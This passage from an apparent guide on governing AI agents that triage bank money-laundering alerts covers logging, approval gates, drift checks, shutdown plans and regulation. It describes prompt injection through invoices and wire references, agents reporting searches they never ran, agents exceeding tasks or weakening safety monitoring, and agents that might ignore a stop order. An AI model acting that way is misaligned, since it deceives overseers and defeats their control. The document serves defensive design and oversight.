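Each agent also needs its own login. If it uses an investigator's, the bank cannot tell which of them closed an alert, and cannot block the agent without locking out the investigator. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* recommends knowing who built and operates each agent, what data and tools it uses, and how to shut it off quickly. This advice is mainly about agents that act for a bank's customers, but it applies equally to the bank's own agents.

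The systems the agent connects to should log its activity, because the agent's own account may be wrong. A useful log records every search and its result, every change, every blocked attempt, and the version of the model and instructions in use. Nobody should be able to edit the log afterwards, and it needs the same protection as the SARs mentioned in it.

An approval gate works best inside the system that carries out the action. For example, the payment system could hold the importer's next wire only after a named employee approves that particular hold. The approval screen should take the amount and payee directly from the payment system, so the employee doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

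### Text written by the people under investigation

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is examining as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Someone who can get text into an agent's input may therefore be able to give it instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Investigations are unusually exposed to this attack because the suspect writes much of the evidence. The importer chooses the reference on each wire transfer and supplies the invoices, and the trading company controls its own website.

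Such instructions can look routine. *CoDeL* (2026) describes a test in which an otherwise genuine rent notice contains a false correction. The correction gives a plausible reason for an extra payment, so each step the agent takes looks like ordinary banking. In a test from *IPIGuard* (2025), the instruction is in the subject line of an earlier payment.

Filters can remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. In tests reported in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a filter cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from about 67% to 16%, and on Llama 3.3 70B from 63% to 9%. It also lowered Llama's score for completing its legitimate tasks from 96% to 79%. A simpler defence, marking where outside text begins and ends, helped Llama slightly but made GPT-4o more vulnerable. Both models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. Even at a 16% success rate, an attacker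 who made ten independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

*IPIGuard* plans the agent's tool calls in advance, which makes it harder for text in a document to trigger new ones. But an investigating agent needs to choose each search based on the last result, which a complete plan would prevent. As a compromise, a bank could let the agent search freely but fix in advance the steps at which it may write or act.

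Torres and colleagues recommend retrieving policies only from approved sources, which stops a customer's document from being mistaken for bank policy. They also recommend filtering the agent's output to remove unnecessary personal details, and restricting access to the counterfactual tests because these could help a launderer.

Text in a document may lead even a read-only agent to make a bad recommendation. For example, an invoice might include a statement that the bank has already cleared the supplier. The bank should rely only on its own records for such claims, and it should send an investigator any alert that involves a document with hidden instructions.

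### Mistakes that need no attacker

An agent may report a check it never made. Suppose it writes "company register searched, no concerns" in the file on the importer's trading company, but the log contains no such search. A reviewer who sees only the file has no reason to doubt the entry. The case system can prevent this by building the list of searches from the log and rejecting any claimed search that is not in the log.

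An agent may also exceed its task. An agent asked to resolve the importer's alert might email her for invoices and mention the deposits, which could tip her off. It might also lower her risk rating to prevent similar alerts. Both actions would help it resolve alerts, so an instruction to work efficiently could encourage them. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A bank should therefore ensure that the agent cannot alter or disable its logs and alarms.

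When several agents share a case, one can pass an error to the next. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 99% of the time, at least one makes a mistake in about 5% of cases. Suppose the agent that gathers the importer's records lists the three wires as money received instead of money sent. The next agent infers $98,000 of overseas sales, and the drafting agent writes a convincing account of a growing business. An agent can also drop a qualifier, so that "possibly the same person" in one summary becomes "the same person" in the next.

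A final check helps only if it goes back to the original records, and the final check in Co-Investigator AI does not. It is safer to attach a record identifier to every claim and have the final check reopen those records.

### Why a team of agents may be less careful than one

Dividing the work can also change what each agent treats as its responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were required to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, so they had to choose which goal to favour. A bank makes a similar choice when it weighs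 missed launderers against the cost of investigations.

In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17.

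Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams, but the difference shrank to about four points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task.

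Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, the combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points and the document alone added 15.

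The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its tasks had goals that no agent could fully meet. Another language model labelled the behaviours in the transcripts, so some labels may be wrong. The results are a reason to test a bank's team of agents as a whole, but they do not predict how large its gap will be.

In the importer's case, an agent that examines only the deposits may notice the odd wires but ignore them because another agent is assigned to review them. To prevent this, the bank can make one agent responsible for the whole case and give every agent a short written rule, such as "escalate unless the records explain both the cash and the wires". The lead agent needs the authority to repeat any step and to escalate. It does not need permission to close the alert or act on the account, and granting those permissions would give one login too much power.

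### Noticing that the agent has changed

An agent that passed its tests in January may perform worse in June because customers and criminals have changed their behaviour, a database has changed its format, or the bank has opened a new line of business. This gradual decline is called drift, and it can happen even if nobody alters the agent.

The simplest measure to watch is the share of alerts the agent closes. In the earlier example, the agent closes 80% of about 1,920 alerts a week (100,000 a year). By chance alone, the weekly share would vary with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,920), or about 0.9 percentage points. A weekly share below 77% or above 83% would therefore be unusual and worth investigating. Real alerts tend to arrive in clusters, so a bank should widen this range to fit its own history.

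A steady share of closed alerts does not show that the agent is closing the right ones. If the number of reportable alerts it wrongly closes doubled from 400 to 800 a year, the share of all alerts it closes would rise only from 80% to 80.4%, which would be easy to miss.

Checking a random sample of closures can detect a rise in the agent's error rate, but slowly. A 5% sample contains about 1,000 closures a quarter, with five errors expected at the original rate and ten if the rate doubles. If the bank suspends the agent at ten errors, it will detect a doubled rate in just over half of quarters, and it will suspend an agent whose error rate hasn't changed in about 3% of quarters. A lower limit would detect more real increases but also cause more needless suspensions.

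The bank can detect a sudden change faster by running the agent every night on a fixed set of old and invented cases. If a change altered the agent's answer on 2% of alerts, a set of 200 similar cases would have about a 98% chance of including at least one changed answer. The bank first has to learn how many answers normally vary from night to night. It should also add new cases regularly, because the set cannot reveal failures on types of crime it does not contain.

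KPMG lists further signs to look for in the log: sudden calls to unapproved tools, logins from unfamiliar places, and actions outside an agent's rules shortly after it reads emails or web pages. For an AML agent, a fall in the average number of searches per alert is also worth watching for, because it may mean that the agent is stopping too early.

### When the supplier updates the model

A supplier may replace a model with a faster, cheaper or more capable one that handles laundering alerts worse. This is a particular concern for teams of agents, since Srinivasan and colleagues found that the size of the safety gap did not follow the models' general ability.

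A bank should have a contract that fixes the model version and requires the supplier to give notice before changing it. The bank can then run the new version alongside the old one, compare their answers, and repeat the release tests before the new version closes any alerts or cases. It needs to be able to return to the old version until the new one has proved reliable. The bank should handle changes to the agent's instructions, tools or data sources in the same way, with checks in proportion to what each change could affect.

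Banks have had trouble keeping track of changes even to conventional software. Crowe's *Lessons From Recent BSA/AML Enforcement Actions* lists important changes to monitoring systems that banks did not properly document or report to the people who needed to know.

### When to suspend the agent, and how

If staff have to debate whether a problem is serious enough, the agent keeps closing alerts in the meantime. The bank can avoid this by agreeing the triggers in advance. These are illustrative:

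| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The weekly closure share leaves its normal range | A person approves every closure until staff find the cause |
| The quarterly sample contains ten errors | Stop automatic closure for the types of alert affected |
| The agent reports a search that is not in the log | Stop automatic closure and check recent files for the same fault |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Allow recommendations only, until the new version passes its tests |
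| The agent tries to use a forbidden tool | Block its login and read the log |
| Details from a SAR reach an outside service | Block all access and call the legal and security teams |

Someone must be on duty with the authority to stop the agent without a manager's permission. An arrangement in which a person monitors the system and can intervene is often called human-on-the-loop, but it does not provide real oversight if that person cannot stop the agent. They should stop it by cancelling its logins, because the agent might not obey an instruction to stop.

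The bank also has to decide what happens to half-finished work when it stops the agent. Unresolved alerts should return to the staff queue with a note that the agent's findings may be unreliable. If automatic closures became final only after a short delay, perhaps two days, the bank could easily cancel the most recent ones. The bank can test these arrangements by practising a stop on a quiet day.

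### The backlog from a two-week stop

At 100,000 alerts a year, about 3,850 arrive in two weeks. The agent would normally close about 3,080 of them and pass the other 770 to investigators. Suppose, as before, that an alert takes an hour by hand, with 40 minutes to gather evidence and 20 to make and record the decision. Someone working 35 hours a week can contribute 70 hours during the two-week stop.

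| What the bank switches off | Extra staff hours | Extra people needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic closure only; the agent still gathers evidence | 1,030 | 15 |
| The whole agent | 3,590 | 51 |

The second figure includes about 510 hours of evidence gathering for the 770 alerts that investigators would have received anyway. If the bank can find only 15 extra people, they will still have about 2,540 hours of work left when the agent restarts, which will take them nearly five more weeks. It is therefore worth designing the agent so that the bank can stop it from closing alerts while it continues to gather evidence, though this helps only if the evidence gathering is sound.

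About 150 of the waiting alerts would be reportable if the usual 4% rate held. A two-week delay would not necessarily miss a SAR deadline, because the 30 days do not start at the alert, but criminal money may keep moving in the meantime. Staff can use a simple rule or the existing risk score to review the most worrying alerts first. A repaired agent could probably clear the rest within hours, but using it is safe only after it has passed its tests again. The bank should also check more of those closures than usual.

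Staff also have to re-examine alerts that the agent closed before anyone noticed the fault. Suppose the connection to a company register starts returning blank pages, and the agent treats them as clean results for six weeks. It closes about 9,200 alerts in that time. If the log shows that 1,200 of them relied on the register, experts can re-examine those in about 1,200 hours, then sample the other 8,000 to confirm that the fault didn't affect them. Without a log of searches, they would have to consider all 9,200.

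### Lessons from older monitoring failures

U.S. Bank, HSBC and TD Bank were all penalized for mismanaging conventional monitoring software. None of the cases involved an AI agent, but a bank could easily make the same mistakes with one.

U.S. Bank limited its monitoring alerts to suit the size of its staff. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) reports that the bank capped alerts from the six monitoring queries that generated the most. As late as 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, it had only 30 investigators. Staff regularly sampled activity just below the alert cut-off, and in the year to November 2011, half of the transactions in these samples led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank responded by ending the sampling in April 2012 and keeping the caps. A later review of part of the period led to more than 2,000 late SARs on transactions worth over $700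 million.

US authorities announced penalties totalling $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN also fined U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000. A bank would repeat U.S. Bank's mistake if it set an agent to escalate only as many alerts as its investigators could handle. If checks on closed alerts find more errors, the bank needs more investigators or a less autonomous agent.

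HSBC suppressed alerts with rules it did not understand. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it £63.9 million for failures in the UK between 2010 and 2018. By 2015, such rules were suppressing 67% of the alerts that its main British monitoring system generated, and nobody reviewed them, according to the FCA's *Decision Notice* (2021). One rule had accidentally suppressed every alert on retail accounts in Wales, and the bank could not find out why the rule existed. When staff reviewed those 89,000 alerts, the bank had to file 1,780 suspicious activity reports (SARs).

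HSBC later re-examined 100,000 of the 4.4 million alerts that its rules had suppressed between 2008 and 2016, including all those on high-risk customers. It filed 68 SARs as a result, of which only five concerned high-risk customers. A bank that re-examines an agent's closures should therefore include customers it does not consider high-risk.

A bank should test a monitoring system with the settings it will actually use. Before HSBC added new monitoring scenarios to its existing system in 2016, it compared them with about 17,000 past SARs and found that they covered 88%. With the chosen thresholds, they would have identified only about 10%. HSBC also added some extra rules, then paused four of them in 2018 because of a backlog. The pause did not clear the alerts those rules had already generated, and HSBC left about 72,000 of them unreviewed for more than a year.

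TD Bank stopped changing its monitoring scenarios during a technology upgrade that it expected to finish in October 2017 but completed in December 2019, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). It limited changes again while it replaced the system, and added no new scenarios for four years. Scenarios that managers had temporarily "paused" stayed off for years. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of the bank's transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. A bank that moves from rules to agents should keep updating the rules until the agents have taken over.

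TD Bank had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018. It hired contractors, but employees described their work as "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent". As the bank worked through the queue, requests to close accounts rose by 62.5% in early 2019 and created a second backlog. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion. A bank planning for its agent to be stopped should therefore train reserve staff beforehand and expect extra work for the teams that file suspicious activity reports and close accounts.

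In public enforcement actions, no regulator appears to have blamed an AI agent for mishandling money-laundering alerts. The closest case is an order that the OCC (2026) announced on 21 May against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. According to the order, the bank's automated triage system closed "a very high percentage" of all alerts, and faults in its logic, data and methodology caused it to close some that needed further review. The order does not describe the system as an AI agent.

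Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) reports that the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. It must appoint a compliance committee and an outside consultant to assess its programme. The summary also mentions weak independent testing and staffing. Bradley's *Community Banks Order Signals Fintech Partnership Scrutiny* (2026) traces the central failure to payment processing that grew without matching controls. An agent could fail the same way if the bank tested it on local shopkeepers and then used it on a new international payments business.

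Newer penalties also concern oversight of monitoring technology. In October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, which admitted the violations in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* reports that the case has alerted compliance officers to the danger of relying on monitoring systems without proper oversight or empowered investigators. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that a US broker-dealer paid $125 million partly because it had not fixed monitoring faults that regulators had identified in 2018. More than 50,000 wires, worth over $10 billion, went unmonitored.

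### Depending on the same few suppliers

FIS and Goldman Sachs both built their agents on Anthropic's Claude models, and FIS sells its agent to other banks. If many banks use the same model, they may all miss the same crimes.

Suppose a launderer's activity raises an alert at each of three banks, and each bank's agent wrongly closes 10% of reportable alerts. All three agents would close the launderer's alerts in 0.1% of cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but in 10% of cases if they share exactly the same weakness. A launderer who discovers what kind of invoice gets an alert closed at one bank could also use it at the others.

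A bank can reduce this risk by having a model from another supplier, or a person, check a random sample of closures. The benefit of a second model may be modest, because different models can learn from similar data and make similar mistakes. The bank can plant errors to measure how many wrong closures the second model catches that the first would miss.

A supplier's outage would also affect many banks at once, and they would compete for the same experienced contractors. A fallback plan to hire 51 people within days may therefore work for one bank but fail if 20 banks need contractors.

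A bank keeps its legal duties when it buys software from a supplier. FinCEN penalised U.S. Bank for failing to have its commercially available monitoring system independently validated. The employee who prepared the bank's own validations was also responsible for managing the system. TD Bank, which was also penalised, had adopted some of its supplier's standard scenarios without considering whether they suited its products.

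The OCC's April 2026 guidance on models covers how to validate suppliers' products but excludes agentic AI. KPMG points out, however, that American AML rules and expectations for managing suppliers contain no exemption for agents.

The contract with the agent's supplier should give the bank access to complete logs, prompt notice of faults and a way to shut off the agent without the supplier's help. The bank should also keep its own copies of the agent's instructions, test cases and past decisions so that it can move to another supplier. It would then have to repeat the tests on the new model.

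## Showing a supervisor that the system is under control

A bank's supervisor will eventually want to see the evidence from testing an agent, measuring its reviewers and practising a shutdown. In April 2026, American supervisors replaced their guidance on models and left AI agents out of the new version. In November, one of them published a guide to examining agents, which is not binding on banks.

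### What the April guidance replaced

Model risk management is a bank's process for testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. From 2011, American banks based this work on guidance from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC issued the new text as Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve issued it as letter SR 26-2.

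The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew an examiners' booklet, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that support AML compliance. The 2021 statement had explained how the general guidance applied to systems such as transaction monitoring, so a bank now has to work that out from the general guidance alone.

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also suit a smaller bank that depends on many complex models. FNBO, with $34.6 billion, is just above that threshold. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism".

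The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The importer's alert could pass through three systems that the guidance treats differently. The fixed rule that raised the alert is not a model, because it uses no such theory. A statistical score that ranked the alert is a model. The agent that investigated it is outside the guidance, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that validated only what the guidance covers would test the score but not the rule or the agent.

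Despite the exclusion, other law still requires a bank using the agent to run an adequate AML programme, report suspicious activity on time and answer for its suppliers. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks have to deal with the risks of these systems even if regulators find them too fast-moving for definitive guidance. The OCC acted on that basis five weeks after the bulletin, when it announced its order against Community Federal Savings Bank. It objected to an automated triage system that closed alerts it should have passed on, and did not need a rule on AI to do so.

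In April, the agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. On 12 June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The request would only start a consultation, so it would not give banks a standard to follow.

### The OCC's guide for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. Its title, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is misleading because the OCC uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". So an ordinary agent that triages alerts counts as "agentic SI", even if it is much less capable than an investigator. The OCC wrote the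 framework with the help of AI and had a person review, edit and approve it.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standard and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for it, meaning the amount of AI risk the board will accept.

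Banks nevertheless tend to follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. A separate OCC rule gives them a reason to, because it lets examiners cite guidance as an example of sound practice, although they may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with it. An examiner could therefore criticise a weak AML programme and point to the framework for a better control, but could not criticise a bank merely for lacking a document that the framework mentions.

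The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. The last column applies each pillar to an agent that triages alerts.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | For a triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | The types of alert it may close, and the actions it may never take |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for purpose | Criminal money goes unreported, or an honest customer loses an account |
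| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Logins that cannot freeze an account, and human approval of closures |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named owner who sees the closure and error rates |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | A practised shutdown and staff for the backlog |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Random samples, planted errors and an independent audit |

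Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what a bank may write down before it deploys an agent and after any material change: what the agent is for, what it is not for, who can start it, which data it can use, and when a person must review or suspend it. The wording is permissive throughout, saying that banks "may" or "could" take each step.

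The model risk component partly fills the gap that the April guidance left. The OCC suggests that some ordinary principles for testing and monitoring models may also help with agents, if banks adapt them to systems whose answers vary or whose supplier keeps updating them. Another component covers data that the agent creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. In AML work, that material can reveal that a SAR exists, so a bank has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

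The OCC's guidance on monitoring draws attention to rare events that could cause serious harm as well as to average performance. This suits alert triage, where an agent can be correct in 99.5% of its closures and still wrongly close one reportable alert in ten, as in the earlier example.

### How the OCC classifies risk and human control

A bank may rate each use of AI by how serious a failure would be, how much decision-making the system does, and how closely people oversee it. The OCC gives these factors more weight than technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By the same logic, an old statistical program that closes low-scoring alerts could deserve more scrutiny than a new language model that collects records for an investigator.

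Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including how easily the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, whether anyone can explain the result, and which other systems depend on it. Closing an alert should rate badly on reversibility, even though it may look like a minor administrative step, because usually nobody looks at the alert again.

The framework distinguishes two forms of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it or the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". Which one a bank needs may depend on the consequences of the agent's actions, how easily they can be reversed, how autonomous the agent is and how much work it handles.

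Practical ability is the harder condition to meet. If closures become final on Friday and a manager reads the report on Monday, the manager can investigate them but is too late to stop them. A short delay before closures become final would let the manager intervene.

A high volume of closures multiplies any consistent mistake, which is a reason to have a person approve each one, but it also encourages shallow reviews. The definition of human-in-the-loop does not specify how good the review must be, so a bank could satisfy it with approvals that catch almost nothing. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would expose that weakness, and this test belongs under the assurance pillar.

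### What examiners ask

Examiners began asking about AI before the OCC published its framework. By June 2026, supervisors from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking detailed questions during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's summary of a Reuters report. The questions covered governance, client data, suppliers, the suppliers' subcontractors, and plans for an AI failure. Reuters reported that they were meant only to improve regulators' understanding.

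One question was whether an AI system can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits. A bank can easily check access from the agent's permissions, but inference is harder to check. An agent without access to earlier SARs might still deduce that one exists if the customer's file shows that a senior investigator reopened the case every 90 days. A bank can test for this by removing the SARs from 100 old files, half of which had one, and asking the agent to guess which files those were. Pure guessing would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the agent can infer SARs from what remains in the files.

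Examiners also asked whether the bank could shut the system down. A dated record of a practice shutdown, showing how long it took and how many alerts returned to staff, is much stronger evidence than a written procedure.

The question about subcontractors is difficult for a bank that buys a finished product. FIS supplies its agent to banks but built it on Anthropic's models, so a bank may have a contract only with FIS while Anthropic controls the model. The bank needs to know whether FIS must pass on Anthropic's notices of changes and faults, and how quickly.

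Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October three American regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank may not know whether its agent uses Chinese technology if the supplier built it on an open model, so it should ask the supplier for the name and origin of every model in the product.

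In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a guide to the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when inspecting a bank's AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The guide covers generative AI, which the federal model guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and giving banks a clearer idea of what to document, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

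The 79% figure is a share of banks, not of their assets, and many of these banks are small. A small bank may be unable to produce the test results that suit a large one. At the community bank in GAO's study, which filed nine SARs from about 7,000 alerts, a random sample of 947 alerts would contain about one that led to a report, so even a perfect result would reveal almost nothing about missed crime. Such a bank could ask its supplier for combined test results from several similar banks, and run its own tests on confirmed old cases and invented ones. It should also tell the examiner that its own sample is too small to support an error rate.

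### FinCEN's proposal on what counts as a failure

FinCEN proposed a rule in April 2026 that would change how supervisors judge a whole AML programme. The rule distinguishes between establishing a programme, which means designing controls that suit the bank's risks, and maintaining it, which means carrying out those controls. If the design is sound, FinCEN would generally penalise a bank only for significant or systemic failures to carry it out.

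The distinction would matter for agents because their mistakes can come from poor design or poor maintenance. A bank that let an agent close structuring alerts without testing it would have a badly designed control. If the agent passed its tests and then got worse after a supplier's update, the design might be sound and the maintenance poor. HSBC's rule that suppressed every retail alert in Wales arguably had both faults, since nobody could explain why it existed or noticed what it did.

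It is less clear when an agent's errors become "systemic". Suppose 40 analysts each wrongly close ten reportable alerts in a year, for 40 different reasons. If an agent wrongly closes 400 such alerts because it misreads one kind of invoice, the harm is the same, but the failure looks far more systemic. A bank that replaces analysts with an agent could therefore face a greater risk of a penalty without missing any more crime. It can reduce that risk by showing that it samples closures often enough to find a repeated error early.

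The proposal also emphasises effectiveness over technical compliance, and would let officials give a bank credit for AI that makes its programme more effective. To earn that credit, the bank would have to prove that its agent brings this benefit. The best evidence is probably a comparison of the share of cases the agent misses with the share the bank's own staff miss.

In July, the Federal Reserve proposed changes to the AML programme rule for the banks it supervises. Those banks' duties stay the same until a final rule takes effect, so a bank should not drop a control just because FinCEN might later treat its absence as a technicality.

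### How other supervisors compare

An international bank may have to explain the same agent to several authorities. Earlier sections covered the EU and UK bodies in the table. Singapore and Hong Kong regulate banks through their monetary authorities. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does not supervise banks itself. The Wolfsberg Group is an association of large banks that publishes principles on financial crime.

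| Body | Document and status | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | **Draft** guidelines, November 2025 | Banks would list their uses of AI, including agents, and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) | Circular, September 2024 | Banks should study whether AI could improve their monitoring for suspicious activity |
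| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Statement of approach, September 2025 | No extra rules for AI; existing rules and senior managers' personal responsibility apply |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) | **Draft** guidelines, June 2026 | Automatic closure only if analysis finds no sign of unusual activity and no other material risk indicator |
| FATF | Recommendations in force, and a 2021 report on new technology | Institutions assess the risks of a new technology before they use it; FATF supports responsible innovation |
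| Wolfsberg Group | Voluntary principles, 2022 | Legitimate purpose, proportionate use, technical expertise, accountability and openness |

The HKMA most clearly encourages banks to use AI for monitoring, and a Hong Kong bank that has not adopted it may have to explain why. In New York, a bank is more likely to have to justify using it. AMLA's draft is the most restrictive on closing alerts, because it would not let even a well-tested agent close an alert that showed unusual activity.

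MAS's draft counts an AI system's complexity towards its risk rating, but the OCC tells examiners that a rating may rest on consequences, autonomy and human oversight instead. A language model that only summarises a customer's file could therefore get a higher risk rating in Singapore than in the United States. A bank with branches in both countries can record each factor separately and let each supervisor weigh them.

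The British approach makes it hardest to leave responsibility with a committee, because a senior manager is already responsible for the bank's controls against money laundering. Buying an AI agent does not move that responsibility to the technology department or the supplier.

Supervisors in Europe also worry about failures well beyond compliance work. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank fear that advances in AI could disrupt markets sooner than expected, so they are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A plan for losing a triage agent is a small part of that work, but if several banks use the same supplier, supervisors may want to compare their plans.

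### Would lighter examinations weaken oversight?

The OCC presented the April guidance as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". It has also stopped examining banks for reputation risk and given community banks specific relief, according to The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies*. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, wants examiners and banks to focus on material financial risks and substantive legal questions. Banking Dive reported that banking trade groups praised the OCC's changes to examinations.

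Some legislators want to go further and encourage AI. In 2025, members of both parties introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, a bill that would let firms test AI projects under their regulators' supervision, with relief from some existing rules. This could appeal to banks because they could test an agent without fearing that every fault they find will become a formal criticism. The present AML system also catches little crime for its cost, so there is a case against punishing banks for trying to improve it.

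Critics believe regulators are relaxing examinations at the wrong time. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight that growing AI risks require. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which left agentic AI out of their guidance during the year.

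In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) takes a position between the two. He accepts that federal guidance did not set rules for AI, but argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure these systems operate safely. His argument depends on examiners being free to use those tools, and Warren disputes that they are.

Older monitoring failures partly support the critics. U.S. Bank's decision to end its sampling and TD Bank's "paused" scenarios could both have looked like technical faults until somebody counted the transactions each bank had missed. But examiners' criticism did not reliably fix such problems either. The broker-dealer that later paid $125 million had known about its monitoring faults since regulators identified them in 2018.

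The focus on material financial risk suits money laundering poorly, because missed reports harm people outside the bank. An agent that wrongly closes 400 reportable alerts costs the bank nothing at first and saves it 400 investigations. An examiner who looked only for likely losses would be less concerned about that agent than about a poor loan model. How closely examiners scrutinize the agent therefore depends largely on whether they treat missed reports as a substantive legal matter, as they should under the Bank Secrecy Act.

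Some technical findings deserve less attention than others. A missing signature on a test report has little bearing on missed crime. But if the bank has no random sample of closed alerts, nobody knows how much crime the agent is missing, and an examiner should be able to insist on a sample before any loss or scandal. A rule that spared banks criticism for lapses like the missing signature, but still allowed it for gaps like the missing sample, would address much of the industry's complaint.

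Lighter rules can also make examinations less predictable. A lawyer named Silvia told Banking Dive that examiner discretion can "cut both ways". He doubts that experienced examiners will suddenly change their views, and expects different teams to interpret the same rules differently. A bank cannot rely on getting a lenient examiner, so it makes sense to prepare evidence that would satisfy a demanding one.

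### An evidence file for one triage agent

The file below is for an invented agent that handles 100,000 alerts a year and proposes to close 80,000 of them. A person approves every closure. The figures follow the earlier examples, in which 4,000 of the alerts are reportable.

| Item | Question it answers | What the file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the agent for, and what must it never do? | It gathers evidence on retail and small-business alerts and proposes to close or escalate them. It never contacts customers, files SARs or changes accounts |
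| Owner | Who answers for it? | The head of AML investigations, by name, with a named deputy who can also stop it |
| Permissions | What can it reach? | A list of its logins, and the result of the latest attempt to make it exceed each one |
| Tests | How often is it wrong? | Experts checked 947 random closures, a number the bank fixed in advance, and found one that should have been reported. The error rate is below 0.5%, with 95% confidence |
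| Review results | Do people catch its mistakes? | Reviewers rejected 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%. They also wrongly rejected 2% of correct closures |
| Changes | Is it still the system that the bank tested? | One model update and two changes to its instructions, each with the date, the reason and the repeated tests |
| Incidents | What has gone wrong, and what did the bank do? | A company register returned blank pages for six weeks. Staff re-examined the 1,200 closures that relied on it and filed four late SARs |

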